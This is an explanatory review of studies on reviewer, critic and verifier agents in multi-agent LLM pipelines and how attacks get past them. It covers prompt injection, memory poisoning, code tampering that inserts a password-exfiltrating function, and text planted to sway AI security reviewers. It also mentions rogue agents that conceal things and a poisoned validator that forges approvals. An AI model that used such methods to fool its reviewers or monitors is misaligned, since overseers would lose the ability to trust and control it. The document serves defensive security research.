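# Review and verification steps in multi-agent LLM pipelines: their effect on security against attack

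## Agent pipelines, attacks on them, and where review fits

A multi-agent pipeline is a software system in which several language-model agents share one job, each passing its output to the next. An agent here means a language model with a role, instructions and usually tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that acts over several steps. Many pipelines include a review step, in which one component, the reviewer, approves, rejects or comments on an agent's plan, output or action. Products and papers also call the reviewer a critic, verifier, validator, monitor or guardrail. A reviewer that catches ordinary mistakes may not stop an attack, because an attacker chooses the input and can look for one that both the agent and the reviewer get wrong.

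A software company might let strangers file requests on its public code repository and use a pipeline of agents to handle them. An intake agent reads each request and turns it into a task, a coding agent writes the change, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and a deployment agent releases approved code to users. Research pipelines can be larger. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built one with ten agents: an orchestrator, which assigns the work, then a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a validator. The reviewer, critic and validator check the other agents' work.

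A similar case to the software example occurred in February 2026 at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly exploited the AI workflow that sorted Cline's incoming requests, along with a weakness in its build system, and obtained publishing credentials. An unauthorised release on 17 February installed an extra program on users' machines. Cline called the program non-malicious, revoked the credential that day and found no evidence of exposed user data. A review step is supposed to interrupt this kind of path from a public request to released software.

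### What the attacker controls

Attacks on pipelines go by many overlapping names, and it helps to sort them by what the attacker has hold of.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads during a legitimate task, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to how developers build agents: trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as one input, with no clear separation between them. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) distinguishes indirect injection from direct prompt injection, where the attacker writes the user's task itself. The stranger's request in the software example doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it is both the task and the untrusted content. Indirect is the better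 label because the company set the agents to work and the stranger only supplied something for them to read.

A forged record is false evidence that the attacker controls and the agent takes as fact, such as an invoice, a log entry, an earlier approval or a note in the agent's stored memory. The record may contain no instructions, in which case a reviewer that looks only for planted commands will miss it. Forging a record in memory is usually called memory poisoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has disappeared.

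When an agent is compromised, the attacker controls its output. An earlier injection may have taken the agent over, or another process may be answering in its place. Bappy and colleagues point out that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow and require no credential, so a substitute in that position passes for the original. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a software-security foundation's list of risks, uses "rogue agents" for a different problem, in which agents conceal things or pursue their own course. This can happen without an attacker.

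In message tampering, an attacker who controls the channel between the coding agent and the reviewer alters or fakes their messages, while both agents work as designed. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, propose that every agent sign its messages cryptographically, which is a sensible defense against tampering. They also credit signing with stopping harmful messages from compromised agents, which is less convincing because a signature shows which agent sent a message, and a misled agent can still sign a harmful one.

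These categories overlap. An injection in a web page can compromise the agent that reads it, and every later agent then receives the attacker's content from an agent it has been set up to trust.

### Where the review step sits, and what it can do

A reviewer can look at the plan before work starts. In the software example, it would read the task that the intake agent wrote and check whether that task matches a reasonable request. This check takes few resources, but approving a plan guarantees little about what follows because, as Bappy and colleagues note, current frameworks don't force later agents to carry out the plan they received.

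Review can also apply to intermediate messages. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the plan includes checks for each subtask, some written as Python code and others as plain-language questions for a model. A verifier runs these checks on the subtask's result, and the subtask fails if any check does. The explanation or error trace then guides another attempt.

The familiar place for review is the final output, as when the reviewer in the software example reads the finished code. The material the reviewer sees varies. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests a separate critic before final acceptance, and in one condition the critic receives the task, the changes and the full record of the agent's steps. (A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and passes it messages.) GitHub reviews final output in a deployed product. The agent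 can read a repository but can only stage its changes, which the system processes after the agent has exited (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). Before anything takes effect, a separate job checks the staged comments and code for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches (GitHub, *Threat Detection*).

An action reviewer decides whether a proposed tool call or command may run. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts each call and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block, or corrective feedback. An agent that gets feedback can revise its plan and retry up to a set limit, after which the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

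Small differences in where a check runs matter a lot for security. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. In the software example, an input check would not cover a web page that the coding agent opened later, and an output check would run after the deployment agent had already released the code. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

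A reviewer may have the power to block work, send it back, comment on it, or escalate it to a person. Only blocking stops anything by itself, since the next agent may ignore a comment. The effect of sending work back depends on what the reviewer can say. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents and ordinary errors, found that naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of insisting that the work was wrong. Escalation brings in someone outside the pipeline, but the Frontier Model Forum worries about people passively clicking through approvals, creating an illusion of oversight.

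### The chance of getting past both

Suppose the reviewer can block, and a block is final. An attack that works through the coding agent must mislead that agent and must then get the resulting code past the reviewer:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent is misled) × P(reviewer approves, given that it was misled)

The second factor can greatly change the attack's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack misleads the coding agent 40% of the time. If the reviewer misses a tenth of the resulting bad changes, the attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, a tenth of the rate without a reviewer. But what misled the coding agent may often mislead the reviewer too. If the reviewer approves half of the bad changes, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is only half the rate without a reviewer.

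The second quantity in the formula is the share of harmful items the reviewer approves among those that come from an agent the attack has already misled. A reviewer's miss rate from a test may be different, because it is averaged over whatever harmful items the testers collected. For example, a test set (the numbers are again invented) might contain 1,000 harmful code changes, of which 900 are ordinary bugs and 100 come from attacks that fooled the coding agent. If the reviewer misses 50 of the bugs and 50 of the attack changes, its average miss rate is 10%, but its miss rate on the attack changes, which is the one the formula needs, is 50%.

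*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of when multi-agent systems help, includes this effect. It multiplies a verifier's recall, the share of real failures it detects, by one minus the probability that worker and verifier share the cause of the failure. A verifier with a recall of 0.9 that shares the cause with the worker in four of nine failures detects 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 of them, which accounts for the whole difference between the two cases above.

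Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express the same idea as a correlation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that an AI system and its AI auditor miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With average miss rates of 0.4 and 0.1, a modest correlation of ρ = 0.3 raises the chance that both miss from 0.04 to about 0.084. If the two miss rates are equal and ρ is 1, both miss as often as either one does alone, so the auditor adds nothing.

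Zero correlation between failures is a poor default assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than independence predicts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a similar result for two agents running on the same model. The first failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one failed, both failed on 2,177. These figures imply that when the first agent failed, the second failed about 92% of the time. No attacker was involved, so the 92% should not go into the formula either, but it shows how far an average failure rate can be from the conditional rate the formula needs.

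### What the studies count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which each study defines for itself. *LongPIBench* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, counts the contaminated inputs on which the model carries out the injected task. It also measures how often the model meets the attacker's goal with no attack present. One small model summarising e-mail did so 2% of the time. Bappy and colleagues count an injection as successful once it has passed through at least two handoffs without a flag, even if the final answer is correct, so the two studies' ASRs are not directly comparable. An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times on a 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

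A reviewer's miss rate depends on how cases with no verdict are counted. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on ordinary work, verifiers wrongly accepted 49.4% of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict. Including 942 cases with no verdict lowers the rate to 22.3%. For security, the lower figure is fair if the pipeline stops work when the reviewer gives no verdict. If work proceeds anyway, both figures understate the share of failing submissions that get through.

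The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a reviewer blocks, and an attacker can raise it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) includes an attack that never got an unauthorised action through but made the validator block legitimate work. With the pipeline's other protections switched off, the false alarm rate was 59.3%. The attack success rate (ASR) would be zero even though the pipeline had largely stopped working.

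Measuring utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, guards against that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on agents that handle transactions. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed less than one task in twenty correctly and without a safety violation. They had found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the survey rates the evidence as weak, but it also calls into question the formula's assumption that blocking an unsafe action ends the danger.

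### Two expectations

The argument for adding a reviewer is that it catches errors the worker missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error had appeared before the failure. A reviewer whose only job is to find such evidence ought to be better at it than a worker busy with the task.

The opposing expectation is that a second model shares the first one's weaknesses and gives the attacker another target. In 88% of the runs where contradicting evidence had appeared, no agent acted on it. Models reviewing finished code in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* barely beat chance. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested payment reviewers and found that a false source could fool all the reviewers who read it into approving fraud, while other attacks got reviewers to block correct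 payments. A reviewer with the authority to approve is also a target in its own right. In *Trust propagation and structural containment*, poisoning the validator's memory led it to forge an approval, and without the other protections the harmful action went through in every trial. The two-factor formula has no term for this route, since the attacker never needs to mislead the worker.

Bappy and colleagues tested attacks on a ten-agent pipeline. After a successful attack, the system recovered at most 22% of the time, and less than 10% of the time when the attack came through retrieved content or hijacked the plan. Plan hijacking ended the job early, so later agents, including reviewers, often never ran. The low recovery rates show that many attacks got past the reviewers, but not how many more would have succeeded without them, because the researchers varied only the attacks and the underlying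 models. Measuring the reviewers' effect would require an ablation, an experiment that removes the reviewer and leaves everything else the same.

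## Coding teams with and without a reviewer

Researchers have compared teams of coding agents with and without a reviewer by having them write the same programs and scoring the results with automatic tests. The early work used mistakes instead of attacks. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into a team and measured how much worse the team's work became. Their paper first appeared in August 2024, and later studies use its two review mechanisms as a baseline.

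### Mistakes planted in six systems

The six systems had between two and five agents each. They worked on four tasks: short programming exercises, arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translation from Chinese, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Huang and colleagues made agents faulty in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's role description so that the agent kept doing its job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the other, the agent was unchanged, but a model altered its outgoing messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each. Huang and colleagues did not tell the other agents about the faults.

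How much a faulty agent lowered scores depended on the team's structure. In linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, scores fell by an average of 23.7 points out of 100. They fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical teams, where one agent oversees the others. Huang and colleagues credit the overseeing agent, which always sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. They tested only two systems with each structure, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the gap. A smaller test on arithmetic problems supports their explanation, though. A faulty agent lowered scores by 6 to 8 points in a four-agent team with a leader, and by 8 to 12 points in one where every agent talked to every other.

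Programming performance fell the most, by an average of 22.6 points, while no other task lost more than 10. Huang and colleagues tested their two remedies, the Challenger and the Inspector, on programming. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's role description, telling it to question the work it receives as well as carry out its own part. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message between the others, checks it for errors and corrects it before passing it on, rather than sending it back as an ordinary reviewer would.

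The paper tested two mechanisms, the Challenger and the Inspector, on one linear and one flat team. The linear team consisted of an analyst, a coder and a tester running on GPT-3.5. It normally solved 76.2% of the exercises, but only 43.3% with a faulty coder. Adding the Challenger raised this to 70.7%, adding the Inspector raised it to 74.4%, and adding both raised it to 75.0%. The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 96.4%, comes from this one case, where the two mechanisms together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 percentage points lost. When the fault was in altered messages instead, they recovered about 93% of the loss, and the Challenger alone did better than the Inspector alone.

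### Recovering from errors and resisting an attacker

A recovery rate of 96.4% means that the team regained 96.4% of its lost performance, measured as the share of exercises whose code passes the tests. The tests only check that a function returns the right answers, so code that does this and also sends a password file to a stranger would pass. A team could therefore recover all of its lost performance and still deliver everything the attacker inserted, so the rate can't be read as the share of attacks stopped.

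The planted errors were also not chosen to evade the Inspector. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did slightly better, because the other agents noticed the damage and asked for a correction. An attacker has good reason to corrupt few enough lines to avoid notice. *ResMAS* (2026) accordingly treats tolerance of ordinary agent errors as a separate problem from defence against attacks.

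Later tests of the same two mechanisms suggest that the difference matters in practice. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) ran the Challenger and Inspector together on GPT-4.1-mini to compare them with their own method. On a task of building programs with graphical interfaces, the team's accuracy was 68.1% without interference. It fell to 47.4% when random changes scrambled the agents' outputs, and to 4.4% when a malicious agent wrote misleading ones. The checks identified 86% of the affected agents in the random case and 46% under attack. Lee and colleagues didn't match the two conditions for severity, so heavier damage under attack may explain part of the gap.

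That experiment didn't include an attacked team without the checks, so it can't show what they added. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for teams that answer questions together. Its ASR is the share of agents that give wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of discussion. Under prompt injection on commonsense questions, the Inspector cut the ASR from 59.3% to 26.9% when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% when they ran on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Against poisoned memory, the Challenger raised the ASR from 44.0% to 54.3% with Qwen3-235B, perhaps because agents that challenge everything also challenge the ones that are right. Both mechanisms helped against attacks through tools with both models. A mechanism that repairs nearly all planted mistakes on one team can therefore halve an attack's success rate, barely change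 it or increase it, depending on the attack and the model.

### A reviewer added to a coding team

*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) comes close to a proper ablation of a reviewer under attack. It compares a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. The tester writes its own test cases and runs the code against them. In the largest team, the reviewer must approve the code before the tester receives it. Each team attempted the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, which Huang and colleagues also used for programming. Bowers and colleagues ran every team on GPT-4.1-mini and on the open 7-billion-parameter models Code Llama and Mistral. They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

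The attacker in this study controls the coder's output, as an insider or someone with stolen credentials might, and adds a function meant to send a password file to an outside address. In one-time tampering, the attacker alters the output once, while in continued tampering they alter every version, including each rewrite. The attack succeeds if the function is still in the code at the end. The attacker writes directly into the code and doesn't have to mislead an agent first, so the first factor in the two-factor formula is 1. Under continued tampering, the ASR of the reviewed team is therefore the reviewer's miss rate.

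| Team | Tampering | ASR, GPT-4.1-mini | ASR, Mistral | ASR, Code Llama | Model calls, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | one-time or continued | 100% | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | one-time | 92.48% | 27.44% | 24.39% | 350 |
| Coder and tester | continued | 100% | 100% | 100% | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | one-time | 1.42% | 21.54% | 19.72% | 847 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | continued | 6.71% | 95.12% | 95.73% | 1,153 |

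With GPT-4.1-mini, adding a reviewer cut the success rate of continued tampering from 100% to 6.71%. The team with a tester but no reviewer solved 97% of the exercises while delivering the attacker's function every time, so its task score could not reveal the attack. The reviewer's instructions only asked it to judge whether the code was correct, and Bowers and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training led it to object anyway. They had still expected an attack success rate of 0%, because a function that sends off passwords doesn't belong in a short exercise and should be trivial to spot.

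Under continued tampering, the attacker altered every version of the code, so the reviewer never had a clean one to approve and could only reject. Bowers and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reviewer approved the code in the final round of review, with at most three rounds allowed. They also report an accuracy of 95.5% for this condition, which must include a lot of code that the reviewer had rejected. A real pipeline with this low ASR would deliver almost no work, and the ASR would stay low only if the final rejection blocked the release. One-time tampering has a better outcome because the coder can write a clean replacement after the rejection.

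The two 7-billion-parameter models were poor reviewers and let through about 95% of the continued attacks. They seem to have seldom objected, since Mistral's reviewed team made 741 model calls with no attack and 813 under continued tampering, while the GPT-4.1-mini team's calls more than doubled.

### A low success rate from bad code

One-time tampering against the coder and tester succeeded 92.48% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini, by far the best programmer of the three models, but only about a quarter of the time with the two weak models. None of these teams had a reviewer.

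The weak models were safer here because they wrote bad code. The attacker's function survives only if the version that contains it survives. GPT-4.1-mini working alone solves about 95% of the exercises, so its first version nearly always passes the tests and goes out with the added function inside. Mistral solves about 31% and Code Llama about 22%. Their first versions mostly fail, the coder writes another, and the attacker's function disappears with the discarded code. The ASR comes out close to the coder's own accuracy in all three cases: 92% against 95%, 27% against 31%, and 24% against 22%. (Bowers and colleagues write that the code must fail its first test for the attack to succeed, but their figures fit only the opposite.)

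This protection is accidental, and it disappeared under continued tampering, where the ASR was 100% for every model. Comparisons of ASRs between models therefore need the accuracy figures next to them. Those figures are also needed to interpret the reviewer's apparent effect on one-time tampering with the weak models, where the ASR dropped by about five points. The drop is within the margins of error, and a few more rewrites could produce it without the reviewer detecting the attack.

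### What the review loop costs

Each review takes a model call, as does each rewrite after a rejection. With no attack, GPT-4.1-mini needed 164 calls as a lone coder, one per exercise, and 347 with a tester. Adding a reviewer raised the total to 529. The reviewed team's total rose to 847 under one-time tampering and 1,153 under continued tampering, or about seven calls per exercise. The team without a reviewer stayed at about 350 throughout because no agent in it rejected the attacker's code.

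Reducing the ASR from 100% to 6.71% thus took 3.3 times as many calls. An attacker whose code is never approved can still double the number of calls the team makes, which is one reason to limit the number of rounds, as Bowers and colleagues did.

More rounds also mean more chances for the reviewer to slip. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1.42% is the chance of missing the function in a single look. Over three independent looks, the chance of missing it at least once is

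1 − (1 − 0.0142)³ ≈ 0.042

The measured 6.71% is higher than 4.2%, but just within the margin of error that Bowers and colleagues report.

The extra calls did not improve the programs themselves. GPT-4.1-mini solved 95.9% of the exercises without the reviewer and 95.3% with it. The weaker models became less accurate as Bowers and colleagues allowed more rounds of review and testing. The Challenger and Inspector are expensive too. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, checking cost $0.155 for every $0.049 spent on the working agents.

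### A separate agent for security

Bowers and colleagues then returned to the coder-tester team and added a security agent at the end. This agent reads only the final code and is instructed to check only for security problems. On the attack most directly comparable with the earlier ones, the ASR with GPT-4.1-mini was 0%. The agent passed 99.19% of clean programs. It adds one call per exercise, for about 514 in total, less than half the number the team with a reviewer used under continued tampering.

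Some of that saving arises because the security agent only gives a verdict. If it rejects a program, somebody still has to produce a clean one.

Mistral missed 95% of the tampered code as a reviewer asked about correctness, but as a security agent it missed none in the comparable attack and raised hardly any false alarms. Its failure as a reviewer therefore doesn't show that a model of this size can't recognise the harmful function. What the model was looking for seems to have mattered a great deal, although the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the agent's place in the pipeline also changed and the harmful code differed slightly. Code Llama did poorly in both roles. As a security agent, it barely distinguished attacked programs from clean ones, flagging 37% of the attacked programs and 27% of the clean ones.

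Coding teams have begun to check security explicitly. The reviewer in *MACGen* (2026) checks separately whether the code works and whether it follows a set of security guidelines, and sends the code back until it passes both checks or the rounds run out. This review is meant to catch insecure code that the team itself has written.

The 0% ASR is for an attacker who doesn't try to influence the security agent. When the attacker put text in the reviewed code to influence that agent, the ASR with GPT-4.1-mini rose to 71.95%.

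### From exercises to real code

Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly small models, ran each experiment only three times and had wide margins of error. HumanEval is also very different from ordinary software work because each answer fits into one function. A harmful addition is much easier to overlook in a project with many files and thousands of lines.

Results from Airbnb suggest how much harder it is to review real code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three much stronger models on 40 code changes that had each introduced a confirmed security flaw into the company's software. The models were given the prompt from Airbnb's own review system. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Opus 4.7 found 18%. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported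 no flaws, mostly because the change was small and looked harmless.

No attacker was involved here, and these flaws were subtler than a function that sends away passwords. The models were also instructed to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a doubtful one, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the flaws when Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri instead had the models audit a repository that already contained a flaw and prompted them to search thoroughly. The task and some of the flaws were different, but this fits the pattern in Mistral's results that the same model can be a good or a bad reviewer depending on the prompt.

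These numbers matter more if nobody else reads the code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review, with people stepping in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. Monperrus concedes that if the same model family writes and reviews code, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. In their experiments, Bowers and colleagues always ran the coder and reviewer on the same model.

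Without a person in between, the reviewer's comments also go straight back to whoever submitted the change. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 159 harmful changes. The reviewer eventually approved 11.9% when the submitter learned only the verdict and 20.8% when the submitter also got the location of the problem and a full explanation. Explanations also help honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which coding agents repaired 8% of rejected changes after a bare verdict and 21% after an explanation. They suggest giving full feedback by default and withholding the details once a security problem comes up.

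They also tried five stronger forms of review on the 33 harmful changes that the default reviewer had approved with full feedback. The costs are for reviewing all 33.

| Form of review | Harmful changes caught, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default review with Sonnet 5 | 0 (by selection) | $12 |
| Default review with a stronger model, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis of the changed files, with confirmed findings blocking approval | 20 | $50 |
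| Fresh inspection of the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the change removes the root cause of the flaw | 23 | $52 |
| Running a supplied test that exploits the flaw | 29 | $73 |

Using a stronger model cost the most and caught the fewest changes. Telling the cheaper model to look for the root cause caught five more at little over half the price. The supplied test caught the most, but it requires someone to already know the flaw and have written an exploit for it, so Gong and colleagues treat it as an ideal reference. It still missed four changes, for instance when the remaining flaw lay on a path that the test didn't cover. None of the 33 changes got past all five defences, which is an argument for combining different checks.

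The catch counts probably overstate the defences' effect somewhat. Gong and colleagues picked the 33 changes because the default reviewer had failed on them, and didn't run that reviewer on them again. Models vary from run to run, so a second run might have caught some of them too. They also didn't test the defences on the other 126 changes, so the overall ASR under each defence is unknown. If the root-cause check also caught everything the default review had caught, it would lower the ASR from 20.8% to 6.3% (10 of 159).

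To test for false alarms, Gong and colleagues gave all six forms of review the genuine fixes for the same 33 flaws, and every review approved. With a sample this small, however, a reviewer that wrongly rejects 9% of genuine fixes would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving all 33.

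## A critic built on the same model as the planner

The shared model in the experiments by Bowers and colleagues is typical. According to *PlanFlip* (Yuhang Wang, 2026), most production pipelines run every agent on one model because this is cheaper and simpler than running several. Wang tested pipelines whose planner, executor and critic shared a model and reported a "correlated-agent blind spot", in which the critic approves a plan that an attack has altered. Wang concludes that mixing models is "a security prerequisite" for multi-agent systems. The experiments in *PlanFlip* support a much weaker claim, mainly because of how Wang counted successful attacks.

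### The experiment

The planner turns the user's goal into an ordered list of steps, the executor carries them out with simulated tools, and the critic compares the goal with the plan and the results. The critic gives a verdict of "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe" and scores how far the plan has strayed from the goal. Wang tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. The main experiment covers 3,479 episodes, each a single run of the pipeline.

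The attacker can put misleading content into the planner's context, the way a web page or tool result could, but can't change the user's goal. The content misrepresents the goal, the order of the work, the facts or the planner's role. It looks like ordinary tool output, and a keyword filter caught none of it. Wang targeted the planner because a bad plan affects every later step, while a corrupted tool result affects only one.

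Wang argues that the blind spot arises because the same content biases both the planner and the critic through their shared parameters. But in the pipeline Wang describes, the critic receives the goal, the plan and the executor's results, not the planner's context, so the misleading content can reach it only through what the planner and executor wrote. A shared backbone could still matter, since a model may be inclined to accept its own altered plan. That would be a different weakness from being misled by the content directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

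### An attack success rate that counts detections

Wang defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attacked episodes in which the critic's verdict is "drifted" or "unsafe", so an attack counts as a success when the critic flags it. "Stealth" is the share in which the verdict is "aligned", and the two rates sum to one.

In two hypothetical pipelines, the attack succeeds against the planner in each of 100 episodes. The critic flags 90 of these episodes in the first pipeline and 10 in the second. By Wang's definition, the first pipeline has an ASR of 90% and the second 10%, although the first is far better protected. The definition also contradicts Wang's account of the attacker's goal, which is to change the plan as much as possible while the critic still reports alignment.

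This undermines the claim that GPT-5 is the most vulnerable of the nine models, with an ASR of 0.68. Wang concludes from that figure that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions that look authoritative. But the figure only shows that GPT-5, as a critic, objected in 68% of attacked episodes. The rate would be high if the planner were easily misled, but also if the critic were good at spotting attacks or objected to plans too readily. With no attack at all, GPT-5 objected to 52% of the travel plans, 17% of the financial reports, and about 18% of plans across all four tasks. Qwen-Plus objected in 57% of attacked episodes and in none of the others, which suggests better judgement.

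The same confusion affects Wang's comparison of the tasks. Travel planning had the lowest ASR with Qwen-Plus, which Wang says is because concrete dates and destinations make deviations easier to detect. But this ASR counts detections, so easier detection should raise it. With GPT-5, travel planning had the highest ASR of the four tasks.

Wang also ran an ablation, removing the critic and leaving the planner and executor. The reported ASR was 1.00 without the critic and between 0.04 and 0.69 with it, which Wang takes as evidence of meaningful filtering. Without a critic there is no verdict to count, so Wang scored every attacked plan as a success on the ground that nothing stood in its way. The two sets of figures therefore measure opposite things. The share of attacked plans that went through without an objection puts them on one scale:

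| Pipeline | ASR as reported | Attacked plans that passed without objection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus or GPT-4o, no critic | 1.00 | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus with critic | 0.69 | 31% |
| GPT-4o with critic | 0.04 | 96% |

The 0.04 is the critic's worst result, although it looks like the best, because GPT-4o objected in only about one of 24 episodes. Qwen-Plus objected in about 22 of 32. If an objection stops the pipeline, a critic that shares the planner's backbone can therefore be well worth including, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared backbone prevents a critic from noticing attacks. Adding Wang's two proposed defences lowered the reported ASR for Qwen-Plus from 0.69 to 0.62, but this doesn't indicate better protection, because it means the critic objected about two fewer times.

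### How much the plans changed

Finding out whether the attacks worked requires a measure that doesn't depend on the critic. Wang provides one, called StepShift:

StepShift = edit distance between the clean plan and the attacked plan ÷ length of the longer plan

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of steps into the other. Replacing two steps of a five-step plan gives 2/5 = 0.4, and inserting one step gives 1/6, or about 0.17.

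A model rarely writes the same plan twice, so these distances mean little without a baseline from reruns with no attack. Wang omits the baseline from the main results but includes it in the detailed results in the appendix, presumably from comparing one clean plan with another. The table shows this baseline beside the critic's objections. The figures are Wang's averages or, where Wang gives none, simple averages of the published results.

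| Model | Critic objected, attack | Critic objected, no attack | StepShift, attack | StepShift, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 57% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 37% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
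| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Part of Wang's claim still holds after this check. In GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models where Wang reports the blind spot, the attacks clearly changed the plans more than ordinary variation would, yet the critics objected no more often than they did without an attack.

The results don't support the claim that GPT-5 was the easiest model to mislead. Its plans vary a lot from run to run even without an attack, and the attacks added only 0.20 to the distance between plans, less than for any other model except o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting the baseline is crude, because the distance can't exceed 1 and a changed step isn't necessarily harmful. However, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also ranks GPT-5 as more robust than DeepSeek-R1, the one model that Wang found fully resistant. That study used different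 tasks, but it counted hijacked tasks rather than the problems a critic flagged.

Wang attributes DeepSeek-R1's zeros to the model's explicit reasoning, which may lead it to check each piece of context against the goal. But its plans apparently never varied, even between clean runs, which is unusual for a language model. A technical fault could produce the same zeros, for instance if the software substituted a default plan whenever it couldn't read the model's output. Someone would need to inspect the plans before counting the zeros as resistance.

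StepShift also doesn't record whether the attacker's goal or desired step ended up in the plan, which an attack success rate would normally count. None of Wang's other measures records this either.

### Two outside judges

Wang checked whether the altered plans were worse as well as different. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B rated how well plans from 200 GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B episodes matched the user's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, without seeing the critic's verdict. Clean plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B.

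This is the paper's best evidence that the critics missed a real problem, but how serious the problem was is less clear. An average of 0.80 could mean that a fifth of the plans were useless and the rest perfect, or that nearly all of them were slightly off. In the second case, a critic with only three labels could reasonably call the plans "aligned".

Wang writes that neither judge shared a backbone with the pipelines it judged, but Llama-3.3-70B rated plans from its own pipeline. The measured deviation is probably still sound, because the main judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, comes from a different family than either pipeline. The overlap does more to undermine the theory that shared parameters made the critic unable to detect the problem. The two judges agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94 overall and at least 0.92 on the attacked episodes, so Llama-3.3-70B approved every attacked plan as a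 critic and then marked such plans down as a judge. If the theory were right, it should have missed the problem both times.

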